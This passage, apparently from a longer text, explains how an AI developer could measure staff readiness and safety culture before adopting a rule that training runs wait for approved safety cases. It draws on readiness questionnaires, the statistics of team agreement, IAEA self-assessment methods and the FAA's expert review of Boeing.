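E-Ready comes from Sweden, where Dannapfel, Thomas and colleagues (2022), in *A Self-help Tool to Facilitate Implementation of eHealth Initiatives in Health Care*, designed it for managers introducing digital tools. Its six dimensions are:

- conditions for change at the workplace, such as skills and resources
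- the respondent's own conditions, such as experience of earlier changes
- support and engagement from management
- readiness among colleagues
- expected consequences for current work
- attitudes to the change

The items use X for the planned change, as in "I can see a need for X at my workplace." The designers left out neutral answers such as "I have no opinion." The questionnaire takes about ten minutes and comes with a manual that suggests actions for areas with low scores.

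Dannapfel and colleagues tested the items on 165 staff at three workplaces. Reliability ranged from 0.56 for the three items on the respondent's own conditions to 0.87 for the five on expected consequences. They say they tried to measure readiness and not its causes, but their questions about resources and management support concern causes by Weiner's definition. This may help a manager, who can act on a specific shortage more easily than on a low total for efficacy. In *Associations between organizational readiness and implementation fidelity in national implementation*, a 2026 study of a new guide for monitoring childbirth in Sweden, 92.6% of staff thought their workplace had the competence to use the guide, but only 73.8% thought it had enough staff.

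Scaccia and colleagues proposed a model that puts causes and attitudes into one formula. In an abstract in *Proceedings from the 9th annual conference on the science of dissemination*, Scott, Scaccia and colleagues write it as R = MC², where readiness is motivation times general capacity times innovation-specific capacity (C² stands for the two capacities, not a square). *Using Implementation Mapping to Build Organizational Readiness* defines general capacity as the ability to function well day to day, and innovation-specific capacity as the abilities a particular change requires. *Elementary Schools’ Response to Student Wellness Needs during the COVID-19 Shutdown* lists six sources of motivation: the change's advantage over current practice, its fit with existing work, its complexity, whether people can try it first, whether they can see results, and its priority.

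Because the components are multiplied, strength in one cannot make up for a near-total lack of another. Suppose the AI developer rates itself from 0 to 1 and scores 0.9 for motivation, 0.9 for general capacity and 0.2 for the ability to write and review safety cases. The average is 0.67, but the product is only 0.16. A company that scores 0.6 on all three has a lower average (0.6) but a higher product (0.22). The formula is a rule of thumb and these figures only illustrate its logic, but that logic fits the developer well, since even a well-funded, well-run company with motivated researchers cannot review a safety case if nobody there knows how.

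In *Development of a comprehensive measure of organizational readiness (motivation × capacity)*, Walker, Brandt and colleagues (2020) set out to turn the model into a full questionnaire. A shorter, 19-element version already exists, and *Implementation of a Digital Health Intervention (CHAMP) for Self-Monitoring of Hypertension*, a 2025 protocol, uses it alongside ORIC. An AI developer could do something similar but simpler by adding a few questions about time, reviewers and expertise to ORIC and leaving them out of the ORIC score.

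### One use before a change

Five US healthcare systems and their home-care agencies planned follow-up care for patients going home after sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Each patient would get a nurse's visit within two days of discharge, and a second visit and an outpatient appointment within a week. In *Organizational readiness for change towards implementing a sepsis survivor hospital to home*, Sang, Quinn and colleagues (2024) sent ORIC to 122 people involved in introducing the plan, and 84 answered. The median total was 52.5 out of 60 among the 51 hospital respondents and 57 among the 33 in post-acute care, who worked mostly for home-care agencies.

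More of the post-acute respondents were leaders, but this did not fully explain the gap. After adjusting for it, Sang and colleagues estimated a difference of 4.39 points (95% confidence interval 0.81 to 7.96), or a little more than a third of a point for each of the 12 items. The planners could conclude that the hospital respondents were probably less convinced or less confident, and that they should talk to hospital staff first.

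The survey did not test why the home-care agencies scored higher than the hospitals. Sang and colleagues suggest that the agencies have a financial incentive to prevent readmissions and that federal rules already require them to make the first visit within two days. Hospitals face penalties for excess readmissions after several conditions, but sepsis is not among them. These explanations are plausible but untested. If the rule on first visits is the reason, the agencies scored higher partly because the plan required less change from them, and the two groups were not rating the same change.

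The planners also could not tell whether 52.5 was good enough, because nobody has established which ORIC scores count as poor or excellent. Both medians were higher than the averages of 41.5 to 49.96 in three earlier studies, but those studies measured readiness for other changes, such as a new model of midwifery. The 51 hospital respondents came from 16 hospitals, about three from each, which was too few to identify a hospital that needed help. People who did not answer may have been less ready than those who did.

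A similar gap at the AI developer, such as 57 for the safety department and 52.5 for the training teams, could arise because the new rule gives the safety department more influence and delays the training teams' runs. Management could easily mistake it for a difference in attitude.

### Where the scores mislead

Scores are often close to the top of the scale. In the sepsis study, at least a quarter of the post-acute respondents gave the highest possible total of 60, and a quarter of the hospital respondents scored 59 or more. *Cross-sectional study evaluating organizational climate, change commitment, and change efficacy*, on HIV testing in Kenyan family planning clinics, reports median commitment and efficacy scores of 1.00, apparently the maximum after rescaling, among both managers and staff. When scores are this high, the questionnaire has no room to record an improvement and can hardly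 distinguish a willing team from an enthusiastic one. The students in Shea and colleagues' second study also found it harder to tell commitment from efficacy when both were high.

High scores can come from people who do not know the answer. In interviews for *Organizational readiness for implementation*, a study of US clinics preparing to improve cancer screening, participants thought that staff might hesitate to choose "I don't know" and pick a positive answer instead. E-Ready is no better protected against this, since it offers no neutral answer. It also has no agreed thresholds, so Fagerström, Festin and colleagues (2026) had to choose their own limits for low, medium and high readiness in *Exploring organizational readiness for the early adoption of a digital obesity prevention*. They found no significant link between any dimension and early adoption.

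Leaders and staff may also have different things in mind when they answer. *Ready for the Triple Aim* found that managers in a Danish obstetrics and gynaecology department rated its readiness significantly higher than staff did. *Lessons Learned From the Implementation of an Integrated Health and Social Care* found the opposite at a centre for children and families, where ten practitioners were more positive than six managers. The practitioners still doubted that they could keep track of progress, while the managers worried about momentum and politics. Each group seems to have rated the part of the change it would have to handle. Sang and colleagues report in one place that scores differed significantly by leadership status and in another that they did not.

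At the AI developer, a vice-president who reads "people who work here" may think of the whole company and of the rule that management has already decided to adopt. An engineer may think of six colleagues and a run due to start on Friday. If the vice-president scores higher, neither is necessarily wrong. The questionnaire should specify which group the phrase refers to, and it should have separate items for leaders' willingness to delay a run and the team's ability to write the safety case.

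### Rewriting ORIC for the safety-case rule

People need to know what a change involves before they can judge it. In the study of non-governmental organisations, Shea and colleagues did not try to give everyone the same information about the planned technology, and they suspect this may be one reason the efficacy results were weaker. Telling staff only that "we are introducing safety cases" would create the same problem. One researcher might imagine a two-page form and another a month of work, and their scores would differ even if they had the same attitude to both.

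The developer should therefore open the questionnaire with a short description of the change, for example: "From 1 March, no training run above the size threshold starts until senior staff have approved its safety case. The training team writes the case, which we expect to take two weeks. A colleague writes a dissent report, and the team answers it." If management has not yet decided the threshold or who writes each document, it is too early to measure readiness.

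The items need the same treatment. ORIC's commitment item on whether people will do "whatever it takes to implement this change" could become:

*People in my team will hold a large training run until its safety case has approval, even if the release is late.*

With the original wording, someone could agree while thinking only of filing the document. The new wording states the behaviour the rule is meant to produce and what people would have to give up for it, which may also lower some of the highest scores.

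The efficacy item on coordinating tasks "so that implementation goes smoothly" could become:

*People in my team feel confident that they can answer a dissent report properly before a run is due to start.*

Both versions ask about the group, as Weiner recommends, but like any reworded items they would need a pilot. They would also be useless for most other changes. If the developer were instead preparing for an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor with access to its internal systems, the commitment item might ask whether the team will share embarrassing results with the evaluator. The efficacy item might ask whether the team can explain its experiments to an outsider without halting its own work.

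## From individual answers to a result for the organisation

Safety culture and readiness are properties of groups, but individuals answer the questionnaires. To find out whether a training team will delay a run until its safety case is approved, the AI developer has to combine the team members' answers, usually by averaging them. It needs more than one answer per team. Storkholm and colleagues criticise studies that surveyed a single representative of each workplace, because the answers may reflect that person's own commitment and confidence.

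Nijstad, Homan and colleagues (2025), in *Data Aggregation in Team Research*, explain when an average can represent a team. Members experience some properties of a team, such as time pressure or climate, in much the same way. Each answer is a slightly inaccurate reading of the same thing, and averaging cancels part of the error. Other properties, such as the spread of members' ages, consist of differences between members and don't require agreement. Readiness in Weiner's sense is a shared state, so members' answers need to agree for the average to represent it. Shea and colleagues point out that if half of an organisation's members rate readiness high and half rate it low, the average describes none of their views.

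An item about the team ("Can your team influence its work pace?") measures something different from an item about the individual ("Can you influence your work pace?") and tends to produce more similar answers. This is another reason to write "people in my team" in the developer's readiness items.

### Agreement within a team

The most common index of within-group agreement, r_wg, compares the spread of a team's answers with the spread that random answering would produce:

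r_wg = 1 − *s*²/σ²

Here *s*² is the variance of the team's answers, which is the sum of their squared distances from the team's average, divided by one less than the number of people. If people answered at random, choosing every option equally often, the variance σ² would be (*A*² − 1)/12 for *A* answer options, or (25 − 1)/12 = 2 on a five-point scale.

Suppose two teams of five rate the statement that a run would wait for its safety case. Everyone in one team answers 3, while the other team answers 1, 1, 3, 5 and 5, so both average 3. The unanimous team has a variance of 0 and an index of 1. In the divided team, four people are two points from the average, so the variance is 16/4 = 4 and the index is 1 − 4/2 = −1. Researchers conventionally report negative values as 0.

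O'Neill (2017), in *An Overview of Interrater Agreement on Likert Scales for Researchers and Practitioners*, objects that setting negative values to 0 discards information, because a negative value can indicate two opposing camps. A team that answers 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 is scattered rather than split, but its index of −0.25 also becomes 0. One alternative is to divide the variance of the answers by 4 instead of 2, because a large group split evenly between 1 and 5 has a variance of 4. The divided team then scores 0, the scattered team 0.38 and the unanimous team 1.

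Researchers usually treat an agreement value of 0.70 as the minimum for averaging individual answers. O'Neill traces this cut-off to little more than a phone call in 1987. Under a later guideline, which Nijstad and colleagues also use, values up to 0.30 indicate a lack of agreement, up to 0.50 weak agreement, up to 0.70 moderate, up to 0.90 strong, and anything higher very strong.

The same value can mean different things on different questionnaires. For a scale of *J* items with an average variance of *s̄*², the index becomes

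r_wg(J) = *J*(1 − *s̄*²/σ²) / [*J*(1 − *s̄*²/σ²) + *s̄*²/σ²]

An average variance of 1.5 is a lot of disagreement on a five-point scale. At that variance, a single item scores 0.25, two items score 0.40, and the seven efficacy items of ORIC score 0.70. A long scale can therefore pass the test even if team members disagree widely.

The index also depends on what counts as random answering. Suppose that staff who want to please management pick 3, 4 or 5 without much thought. Such answers have a variance of only 0.67. A team that answers 3, 4, 4, 5 and 5 has a variance of 0.7, so its index is 0.65 by the usual formula but slightly below zero if 0.67 is used as the variance of random answers. O'Neill recommends reporting several indices. Managers will more easily understand the average distance from the team's mean, which is 0 points for the unanimous team and 1.6 for the divided one. A common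 upper limit for this distance is *A*/6, or 0.83 on a five-point scale.

### Differences between teams

The index r_wg describes one team at a time. The two intraclass correlations use the answers of all the teams together. ICC(1) is the share of the variation in individual answers that team membership accounts for, and ICC(2) is how reliably the team averages distinguish one team from another. For teams of *n* people:

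ICC(1) = (MSB − MSW) / (MSB + (*n* − 1)MSW)

ICC(2) = (MSB − MSW) / MSB

MSB, the mean square between teams, is the variance of the team averages multiplied by *n*. MSW, the mean square within teams, is the average variance inside them. (Shea and colleagues' appendix prints MSB where the last MSW of the ICC(1) formula should be.)

Suppose the developer has ten teams of five, with an MSB of 1.8 and an MSW of 0.8. ICC(1) is 1/(1.8 + 3.2) = 0.20, so team membership accounts for a fifth of the variation. ICC(2) is 1/1.8 = 0.56. If the teams had 20 members each and the same ICC(1), ICC(2) would be 0.83, because an average of 20 answers is more reliable than an average of five.

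By the usual guideline, an ICC(1) of 0.01 is a small effect, 0.10 is medium and 0.25 is large, while ICC(2) should be at least 0.60 or 0.70. Some researchers set other limits. *How does psychosocial safety climate affect safety behavior in the construction industry* requires an ICC(1) above 0.05, and an ICC(2) and r_wg above 0.7. Its data from construction workers met these limits, with an ICC(1) of 0.21, an ICC(2) of 0.75 and an r_wg of 0.92.

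When teams are small, ICC(2) may fall below a fixed limit even if the teams do differ. Nijstad and colleagues examined studies from five leading journals and found an average ICC(2) of only 0.58. They think a low value may reduce statistical power more than it harms the measure's validity. *The ripple effect of strain in times of change* found 0.59 for readiness and averaged the answers anyway, noting that many scholars consider the 0.60 limit arbitrary. That seems reasonable, but the study did the same for psychological safety with a printed ICC(2) of 0.036. Unless that figure is a misprint, the team averages could hardly distinguish one team from another.

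High agreement can also occur alongside very low intraclass correlations. In Shea and colleagues' survey of non-governmental organisations, change efficacy had an average r_wg(J) of 0.82, which counts as strong agreement, but an ICC(1) of 0.02 and an ICC(2) of 0.16. Members would have agreed almost as well with people from the other organisations as they did with their own colleagues. Woehr, Loignon and colleagues (2015), in *Justifying Aggregation with Consensus-Based Constructs*, call this pseudo-agreement. They compared real student teams with randomly assembled "pseudo teams" and concluded that a high r_wg is hard to interpret when teams barely differ.

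If nearly everyone at the developer answers 4, any five employees will seem to agree. An average of 4 then describes the company fairly but cannot identify the team that needs help. *On the usefulness of the ICC(1) and R WG index* reports simulations in which ICC(1) affected statistical power (the chance of detecting a real relationship) but the average r_wg did not. A developer that wants to compare teams' readiness with their later behaviour should look at ICC(1) as well as r_wg.

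### When a team disagrees

Shea and colleagues found too little agreement in two of their ten organisations. One of them had a high average for commitment, 4.02, but an agreement index of only 0.57. Its index for efficacy was 0.78, above the conventional threshold of 0.70. But in the researchers' simulations, random answers from a similar group produced an index above 0.81 in 5% of cases, so 0.78 was not clearly better than chance.

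Some researchers drop such teams from the analysis. Nijstad and colleagues think this loses potentially useful information, and it would defeat the AI developer's purpose, since a divided team still trains models. They suggest first checking whether the answers form two camps, scatter randomly or include one person far from the rest. If one person rates psychological safety much lower than everyone else, the others may be excluding that person. The next step is to ask why some teams agree less than others, for example because they are new or large, and then which members deviate from their team's average.

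The developer can also calculate agreement separately for subgroups and then combine the results. In the divided team above, the two people who answered 1 agree perfectly, as do the two who answered 5. But almost any set of answers can be sorted into agreeing subgroups afterwards, and O'Neill warns that such groupings may be due to chance. The developer could avoid this by choosing the groups before the survey, for instance the people who write safety cases and the people who run the training.

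*Scaling-up the Systems Analysis and Improvement Approach* (Sherr, Ásbjörnsdóttir and colleagues, 2019) describes a trial in Mozambique of a programme that teaches clinic staff to find and remove bottlenecks in the care that prevents mothers from passing HIV to their children. Under the protocol, eight staff, including managers, answer ORIC at each of 36 health facilities in 12 districts, for a total of 288 people. The researchers decided in advance to test whether the answers agreed enough to average. If they did not, the analysis would use the variability within each facility instead of its mean.

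Writing this down beforehand removes the temptation to choose whichever measure gives the more welcome result, but the plan gives no cut-off for sufficient agreement. Variability also can't replace the level of readiness, because it is zero both in a facility where everyone answers 2 and in one where everyone answers 5. Staff answered ORIC one to three months after the programme reached their facility, so the scores are not a baseline. An AI developer could also decide in advance how to choose the measure, but should survey earlier and report the full distribution of answers whenever members of a team disagree.

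### Splits that disappear in the total

Suppose 120 engineers rate the statement "The company can review every safety case properly" at 4.2 on average, and 30 safety staff rate it at 2.4. (These figures, like the others about the developer, are illustrations.) The pooled average is (120 × 4.2 + 30 × 2.4)/150 = 3.84. Management would probably be satisfied with 3.84, although the safety staff, who would do the reviewing, think it cannot be done. Counting the two departments equally would give 3.3, which describes neither department any better.

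An agreement index for the whole company may not reveal the split. If both averages hold for each of ORIC's seven efficacy items, and answers within each department have a variance of 0.5, the variance across all 150 people is about 1.02. The seven-item index is then 0.87, which counts as strong agreement.

Pooled averages also change when the workforce does. If the developer hires another 60 engineers who answer like its current engineers, its average rises from 3.84 to 3.94, although nobody has changed their mind. The developer should report results by department and by role, and compare each group with its own baseline.

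### People who do not answer

Suppose that 60% of staff respond and 80% of them are favourable. Then 0.60 × 0.80 = 48% of all staff have answered favourably. The true share is between 48%, if everyone in the 40% who did not respond is unfavourable, and 88%, if they are all favourable. Most staff could therefore oppose the rule even though 80% of respondents favour it.

The range is as wide as the share of people who did not answer. Storkholm and colleagues report a response rate of 72%, but 284 answers from 403 people is 70%, which leaves a range of 30 percentage points. In the US aviation regulator's trial, where the researchers kept answers from 37.2% of staff, the range would be about 63 points. Surveying a bigger workforce at the same response rate does not narrow the range.

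Both extremes are unlikely, but narrowing the range requires an assumption about the people who did not respond. Staff who are too busy to answer may also be too busy to write a safety case, and those who fear consequences have a reason not to answer. The problem is worst in small teams. If three members of a team of five answer 4, 5 and 5, their average is 4.67, but the whole team's average could be anything from 3.2 to 4.8.

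### Groups too small to report

Confidentiality is one reason to set a minimum group size for reporting results, such as the aviation regulator's minimum of eight. In a team of three, anyone who knows the average and their own answer can work out the sum of the other two answers.

A minimum group size does not fully protect respondents. If the developer publishes an average of 3.5 for a department of 12 and 4.0 for a team of eight within it, a reader can subtract one total from the other to find that the remaining four people averaged 2.5. Unanimous answers reveal everyone's opinion regardless of group size. Publishing r_wg adds to the risk, because an average of 3 with an index of 1 means everyone answered 3. Whoever analyses the survey should therefore check all the published tables together and withhold the index for small or unanimous groups.

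The other reason for a minimum group size is that averages from small groups are unreliable. Nijstad and colleagues describe a method that moves unreliable team averages towards the overall average. If a team of five scores 2.5, the company average is 3.7 and the reliability of team averages is 0.56, the adjusted score is 3.7 − 0.56 × 1.2, or about 3.0. The team is still below the company average, but by about 0.7 points instead of 1.2.

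Merging small teams solves both problems but can bring back the pooling problem. Merging teams that do similar work is safer than merging teams that only share a manager. If a safety team of three has no suitable team to merge with, the company should leave it out of the tables and ask for its members' views in another way.

### Comparisons with other organisations

Management will want to know whether 3.84 is good. Comparing it with a published average is easy but can mislead, even when the questions are identical, because the mix of respondents may differ. Suppose that managers average 4.5 and other staff 3.5 at each of two companies. If managers make up 10% of respondents at one company and 40% at the other, the companies score 3.6 and 3.9, although the average for each role is the same at both.

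Some differences between organisations are mostly chance. The efficacy averages of Shea and colleagues' ten organisations ranged from 3.41 to 4.39, but the ICC(2) was only 0.16, which means that most of the variation between those averages was noise. A second survey might well have put the organisations in a different order.

An outside average also doesn't show how much readiness is enough. A developer could score above most hospitals and still have one training team that intends to start its run early. It would be more useful to set a standard before the survey, for example that at least 80% of every training team agree that a run would wait for its safety case. People who don't respond would count as unfavourable.

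## Interviews, observation and company records

Even honest questionnaire answers can be a poor guide to behaviour, because people often misjudge how they would act in a situation they have not yet faced. Assessors therefore also talk to staff at length, watch them work and check what they did in the past.

The organisational psychologist Edgar Schein divided culture into three levels, which help explain why these sources can differ. Visible practices, which he called artefacts, are what a newcomer can see or hear, such as forms, meetings and who speaks first. Stated values are what people say they believe. Unspoken assumptions are the shared beliefs that underlie both, and employees can seldom report them.

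At the AI developer, the safety-case template is a visible practice, and "we would never rush a dangerous run" is a stated value. An unspoken assumption might be that nobody can move a booking for computing time, which would determine what happens when a safety case is two days late. An assessor might infer this assumption after attending a dozen planning meetings in which nobody asks whether the start date could change.

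The IAEA's *Performing Safety Culture Self-assessments* (2016) uses a similar model and warns against reducing culture to "the way we do things around here". In the IAEA's view, changing policies and procedures rarely changes the culture if the underlying assumptions stay the same, though managers often expect it to.

### How an IAEA self-assessment works

The method has nine steps. Senior managers first agree on the scope and commit time and staff. The organisation then trains a team, plans the assessment, explains it to everyone, collects the evidence, analyses it, summarises the findings, discusses them with managers and staff, and acts on them. A follow-up comes 6 to 18 months later. The team usually has 8 to 12 members from all levels and functions, with at least one specialist in safety culture. The IAEA advises organisations to get outside help the first time.

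The team uses several methods and analyses each separately before combining the results. Document review covers policies, procedures, performance data and investigations of past events. These documents show how the organisation intends to behave, and sometimes that it has copied another company's process without adapting it. However, they may have been written mainly to satisfy a regulator. At the AI developer, assessors could read past incident reviews to see whether they stop at one person's mistake or also explain why the mistake was easy to make.

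A survey lets everyone give their views and lets the team compare groups. The IAEA regards a response rate below 70% as a threat to validity, and the rate in the US aviation regulator's trial was far lower.

In a semi-structured interview, the assessor asks general questions on chosen topics, such as how people make operational safety decisions. In an unstructured interview, the assessor asks a few very open questions, lets the interviewee lead the conversation, and notes what they care about and what they avoid. Interviews are not anonymous, and staff may see the interviewer as management's representative. As in questionnaires, it helps to ask about specific events, with prompts such as "Tell me about the last time somebody wanted to stop a run."

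Focus groups let assessors hear people's views and watch how they treat each other. If a junior researcher stops talking after a director disagrees with her, that is also evidence about the culture. But one dominant participant can distort what the rest of the group says, so the discussion needs a skilled facilitator.

In this method, the observer only describes what happens, whereas an ordinary inspector compares the work with a standard. People behave differently when somebody is watching, and specialists tend to notice problems in their own field. At AI developers, much of the work also takes place in chat channels and code reviews, which an observer who only attended meetings would miss.

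The team describes the culture before judging it, which is the method's most distinctive feature. For example, the team might first record that nobody questioned the risk estimate in seven of nine approval meetings, and only then judge that a questioning attitude is weak. An assessor who starts with the judgement is likely to notice the meetings that confirm it and overlook the other two. Staff can also correct a description more easily than they can dispute a judgement.

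For the judging stage, the 2016 guide uses five characteristics of a strong safety culture. The IAEA later published its ten-trait model, which it also planned to use in its independent assessments, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA launches tool for enhancing safety culture*. An AI developer could use either list, or write its own standard before collecting evidence.

These methods rely heavily on the assessors' judgement. The IAEA opposes turning interviews into numbers and treats the final interpretation as a starting point for discussion, not as the truth about the organisation. Each assessor should look for themes in the material independently before the team compares notes. If two assessors find different themes in the same transcripts, that suggests the team's results are less reliable.

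### Maturity ladders

Some assessors make the judgement with a ladder of stages. The best-known version is by the psychologist Patrick Hudson, who built on an earlier typology by the sociologist Ron Westrum. Its five stages might look like this at an AI developer:

- **Pathological:** people mainly want to avoid getting caught. A team backdates its safety case.
- **Reactive:** the company acts after something goes wrong. It writes the safety-case rule in the week after an incident.
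- **Calculative:** the company has systems and collects numbers. It counts approved safety cases but seldom asks whether they are any good.
- **Proactive:** people look for problems before they cause harm. Reviewers reopen approved safety cases to find weak arguments.
- **Generative:** safety is part of everybody's ordinary work. Engineers stop their own run and tell other teams why.

Managers can understand a ladder quickly and use it to decide what to improve next. The main objection is that it imposes a single path on every organisation. A young AI company might have hardly any formal systems but staff who readily stop runs and share bad news. On Hudson's ladder, it would be generative in one respect and not yet calculative in another. Managers who then focused on the missing paperwork because calculative is the "next" stage could damage what already works.

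The IAEA also warns against using results as a report card, saying that each organisation's culture is unique and can't be directly compared with another's. That goes a little far, since backdating a safety case is bad at any company. The ladder is easier to defend when it describes separate topics, such as reporting or planning, than when it gives a whole company one grade.

### What records can show

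Company records can show what people did when no assessor was present. They are less vulnerable to flattering answers than interviews are, but each record can plausibly be interpreted in at least two ways.

| Record | What it may show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Near-miss reports | Staff notice problems and trust the company enough to report them | Few reports may mean few problems or fear of reporting |
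| Overdue corrective actions | The company is slow to fix known problems | Managers can extend deadlines or close an action on paper |
| Waivers | Leaders often let teams skip a rule | Having no waivers may mean that teams skip the rule without asking |
| Launches delayed for safety | Safety sometimes wins against the schedule | Having no delays may mean good preparation, and some "safety" delays have other causes |

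Suppose one team has 20 near misses in a year and reports 18 of them, while another has 40 and reports 4. The second team looks far safer in the company's records, although it had twice as many near misses. To interpret the report counts, the developer needs an independent estimate of how many events occurred. AI developers have an advantage here because their computers log when each training run starts. If the logs show 12 runs that started before approval and staff reported 3 of them, the reporting rate for such events is 25%. But the logs don't record a researcher's unspoken doubts about a safety case.

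The rate of overdue actions is easy to manipulate. If 10 of 40 open actions are overdue, the rate is 25%. A manager who extends eight of the deadlines reduces it to 5% without fixing anything, so the developer should count from the original deadlines. Delays and waivers need a suitable denominator. If reviewers found serious flaws in the safety cases for only three of 50 runs, and the company delayed two of those three, its delay rate is better measured as two in three than as two in 50.

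A record without accidents may be the most misleading company record. Wasil, Clymer and colleagues (2024), in *Affirmative safety*, quote the physicist Richard Feynman on the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Feynman argued that erosion in the shuttle's equipment was a warning that it was not working as designed, and that earlier flights without a catastrophe did not guarantee the next would be safe unless engineers completely understood the problem. Similarly, even if each of an AI developer's training runs had a 26% chance of causing serious harm, ten runs would pass without such harm about 5% of the time (0.74^10). This assumes that every run carries the same risk, and later models may be more dangerous.

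### The expert panel on Boeing

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019. The 2020 law that requires the US aviation regulator, the FAA, to survey its own staff also ordered an expert review of Boeing's safety culture. The FAA appointed 24 reviewers from NASA, its own staff, airlines, other manufacturers, unions, universities and elsewhere, and they worked from March 2023 to February 2024.

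The review also covered Boeing's unit members, more than 1,000 employees who approve designs, witness tests and carry out inspections on the FAA's behalf. Boeing pays them, but they have to judge its work independently. An employee who writes a dissent report at an AI developer would face a similar conflict, without the legal protection that unit members have.

In the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*, published in February 2024, the panel described three kinds of evidence:

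- **Documents:** Boeing supplied more than 4,000 pages. The panel analysed over 100 procedures and policies.
- **Surveys:** the panel examined responses to seven surveys by Boeing and two unions, which represent machinists and engineers. It sorted the responses into positive and negative and paid particular attention to what people seemed to mean.
- **Interviews:** the panel held more than 250 interviews of at least an hour each over 11 weeks. They covered six Boeing sites and people from line workers to a board member, as well as FAA staff.

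Boeing's written safety management procedures followed the international and FAA frameworks, and the FAA had accepted the system in 2020. Boeing had also set up a reporting portal called Speak Up, appointed a chief aerospace safety officer and moved administration of the unit members away from the design engineers. The panel acknowledged that this last change had reduced the opportunities for retaliation.

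The interviews and union surveys, by contrast, showed that many employees did not know about the company's safety culture work or understand its purpose. Staff in every kind of role doubted that the new safety programme would last. Some engineers who had a new supervisor on paper still reported to the old one. The panel concluded that there was a "disconnect" between senior management and the rest of the organisation. One member, Javier de Luis of MIT, told senators in April 2024 that staff hear that safety is the first priority but see that this is true only while production stays on schedule (WVTF, 2024).

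Boeing's records could have misled an assessor. Employees doubted that Speak Up was anonymous and preferred to tell their managers about problems. Those reports did not consistently enter the safety system, so a low count there would not have meant that problems were rare. Some employees hesitated to report at all because the managers who decided their pay and discipline could end up investigating their reports. Boeing tracked how many people completed its safety training but not what they learned. It also supplied no measurements of whether the reforms to protect unit members had worked when the panel asked for them.

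In 2022, Boeing's policy called safety the company's top priority, but the FAA panel calculated that product safety made up only about 4% of that year's annual incentive award for executives. Safety could also affect an executive's individual assessment, so 4% probably understates its role in pay.

The panel recommended that Boeing hold periodic surveys with leaders' backing, return the results to those leaders promptly, and track corrective actions until they were complete. It also recommended that Boeing bring in outside professionals to assess its culture. These recommendations suggest that the panel saw weaknesses in how Boeing ran its own surveys and used the results, but they do not show that the results were false. The panel did not fault the survey questions or publish the scores.

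In an earlier Boeing survey, from 2016, 29% of engineers said they felt pressure over work they certified for the FAA, according to Fortune (2019). That share is alarming for an independent safety check, but a manager could have made it sound reassuring by saying that 71% reported no such pressure.

The panel's evidence has limits. It published no counts of interview answers, so readers cannot tell how many people feared retaliation, and it did not explain how it chose the interviewees. It used surveys from two unions, and representatives of both were on the panel. The panel said its concerns increased after serious quality problems at Boeing became public during its work. On the other hand, some interviewees mentioned a briefing from Boeing's lawyers before their interviews, which is more likely to have softened their criticism than sharpened it. De Luis also told the Senate Commerce Committee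 that the report was a consensus with no dissenting opinions, although the panel included FAA staff and employees of other manufacturers.

The panel made 53 recommendations and asked Boeing for an action plan within six months. Boeing first replied that it had taken important steps but had more work to do (ABC 17 News, *Aviation safety panel finds Boeing culture included safety ‘gaps,’ fear of retaliation*). In September 2024, the FAA agreed with all 53 recommendations and said it was tracking the completion of each one (*Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)*, 2024). Records of completion can mislead, because Boeing could "enhance and better explain" the anonymity of Speak Up, as the panel recommended, and employees might still not trust it. Only new interviews or a new survey could establish whether they do.

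### Weighing methods that conflict

At Boeing, the conflict was mainly between the documents on one side and the interviews and union surveys on the other. Both could be accurate, because documents are good evidence of which rules exist and poor evidence of whether staff understand or trust them. An AI developer can apply the same reasoning more generally: *for each question, give the most weight to the source closest to the answer that the people under assessment had the least power to shape.*

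Computer logs are the source to rely on for whether runs wait for approval. If a team scores 4.5 out of 5 on willingness to wait but the logs show that four of its ten runs started early, the logs should carry more weight than the score. Assessors should then ask the team about those four runs. The team may have misunderstood the threshold, or a director may have told it to go ahead.

Confidential interviews by outsiders deserve more weight than a low number of reports in judging whether people are afraid to speak up, because fear and an absence of problems would both produce few reports. But a few interviews cannot establish how common the fear is. If 5 of 20 interviewees describe retaliation and a survey with a high response rate finds little fear, the developer should not dismiss the five or assume that a quarter of the company is afraid. It should check whether the five come from the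 same team and whether their accounts include details that someone else can confirm.

Some conflicts in the evidence will remain when the new rule is due to start. The FAA panel made Boeing responsible for demonstrating its commitment to safety, and Wasil and colleagues likewise want AI developers to prove that their risks are acceptably low. On that principle, the developer should plan for the less favourable reading whenever specific, credible evidence supports it. If the survey suggests that a team will wait but several of its members privately expect an early start, management could require a second person to release the computing time. This would be a small burden if the survey turned out to be right.

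## Which measures predict adoption

By now the AI developer may have readiness scores, culture scores and records for each of its training teams. To use these to predict which teams will hold a run until senior staff approve its safety case, the developer needs evidence that similar scores have predicted similar behaviour elsewhere. *The relationship between baseline Organizational Readiness to Change Assessment subscale scores* (Hagedorn and Heideman, 2010) cites a review that found only four studies linking readiness to results for whole organisations, all of which measured the two at the same time.

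Several research teams have since surveyed staff first and recorded the outcome later. Their results slightly favour readiness scores, but most of the studies are small, and some of the published statistics look stronger than the data justify.

### Four tests for a claimed prediction

Anyone who claims that a score predicts adoption should be able to answer four questions:

1. Did people answer the questionnaire before the change began?
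2. Does the outcome come from records, or from the opinions of the people who answered?
3. Did the study cover enough organisations or teams, as opposed to enough respondents?
4. Could earlier results have shaped the score?

Readiness can look like a strong predictor of adoption when studies measure it after the change and rely on people's reports rather than records. Helfrich and colleagues describe one study in which readiness accounted for 47% of the variation in how well cardiac surgery programmes carried out quality improvements. In another, based on reports from hospital executives, readiness scores distinguished successful changes from failed ones with an "area under the curve" above 0.84. This means that in a randomly chosen pair of one successful and one failed change, the successful one would have the higher readiness score more than 84% of the time. But both studies asked about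 readiness and the outcome after the change, when respondents already knew how it had gone.

The halo effect can distort such studies. In research that Helfrich and colleagues cite, it produced correlations of 0.47 to 0.91 between very different qualities. In other experiments, changing what people heard about their team's performance changed how they rated its dynamics.

The number of organisations matters because a study can have hundreds of respondents but only a few outcomes. Suppose a study surveys 300 people in ten training teams, and the outcome is the share of each team's runs that waited for approval. The study then has ten outcomes, and a correlation has to reach about 0.63 to pass the conventional 5% significance test. With 40 teams the threshold is about 0.31, and with 100 it is about 0.20. Surveying more people in each team makes the team averages more reliable but doesn't increase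 the number of outcomes.

Past results are the hardest problem to rule out. A team that has always finished its reviews on time will probably rate its ability highly and finish its next safety case on time as well. Its survey score predicts adoption correctly, but so would its past record, which the company already has. A readiness survey is useful for forecasting only if it improves on the forecast from that record. Helfrich and colleagues also warn that general morale can affect both the answers and later performance, so surveying people first does not fully solve the problem.

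### Swedish nurses and an app for parents

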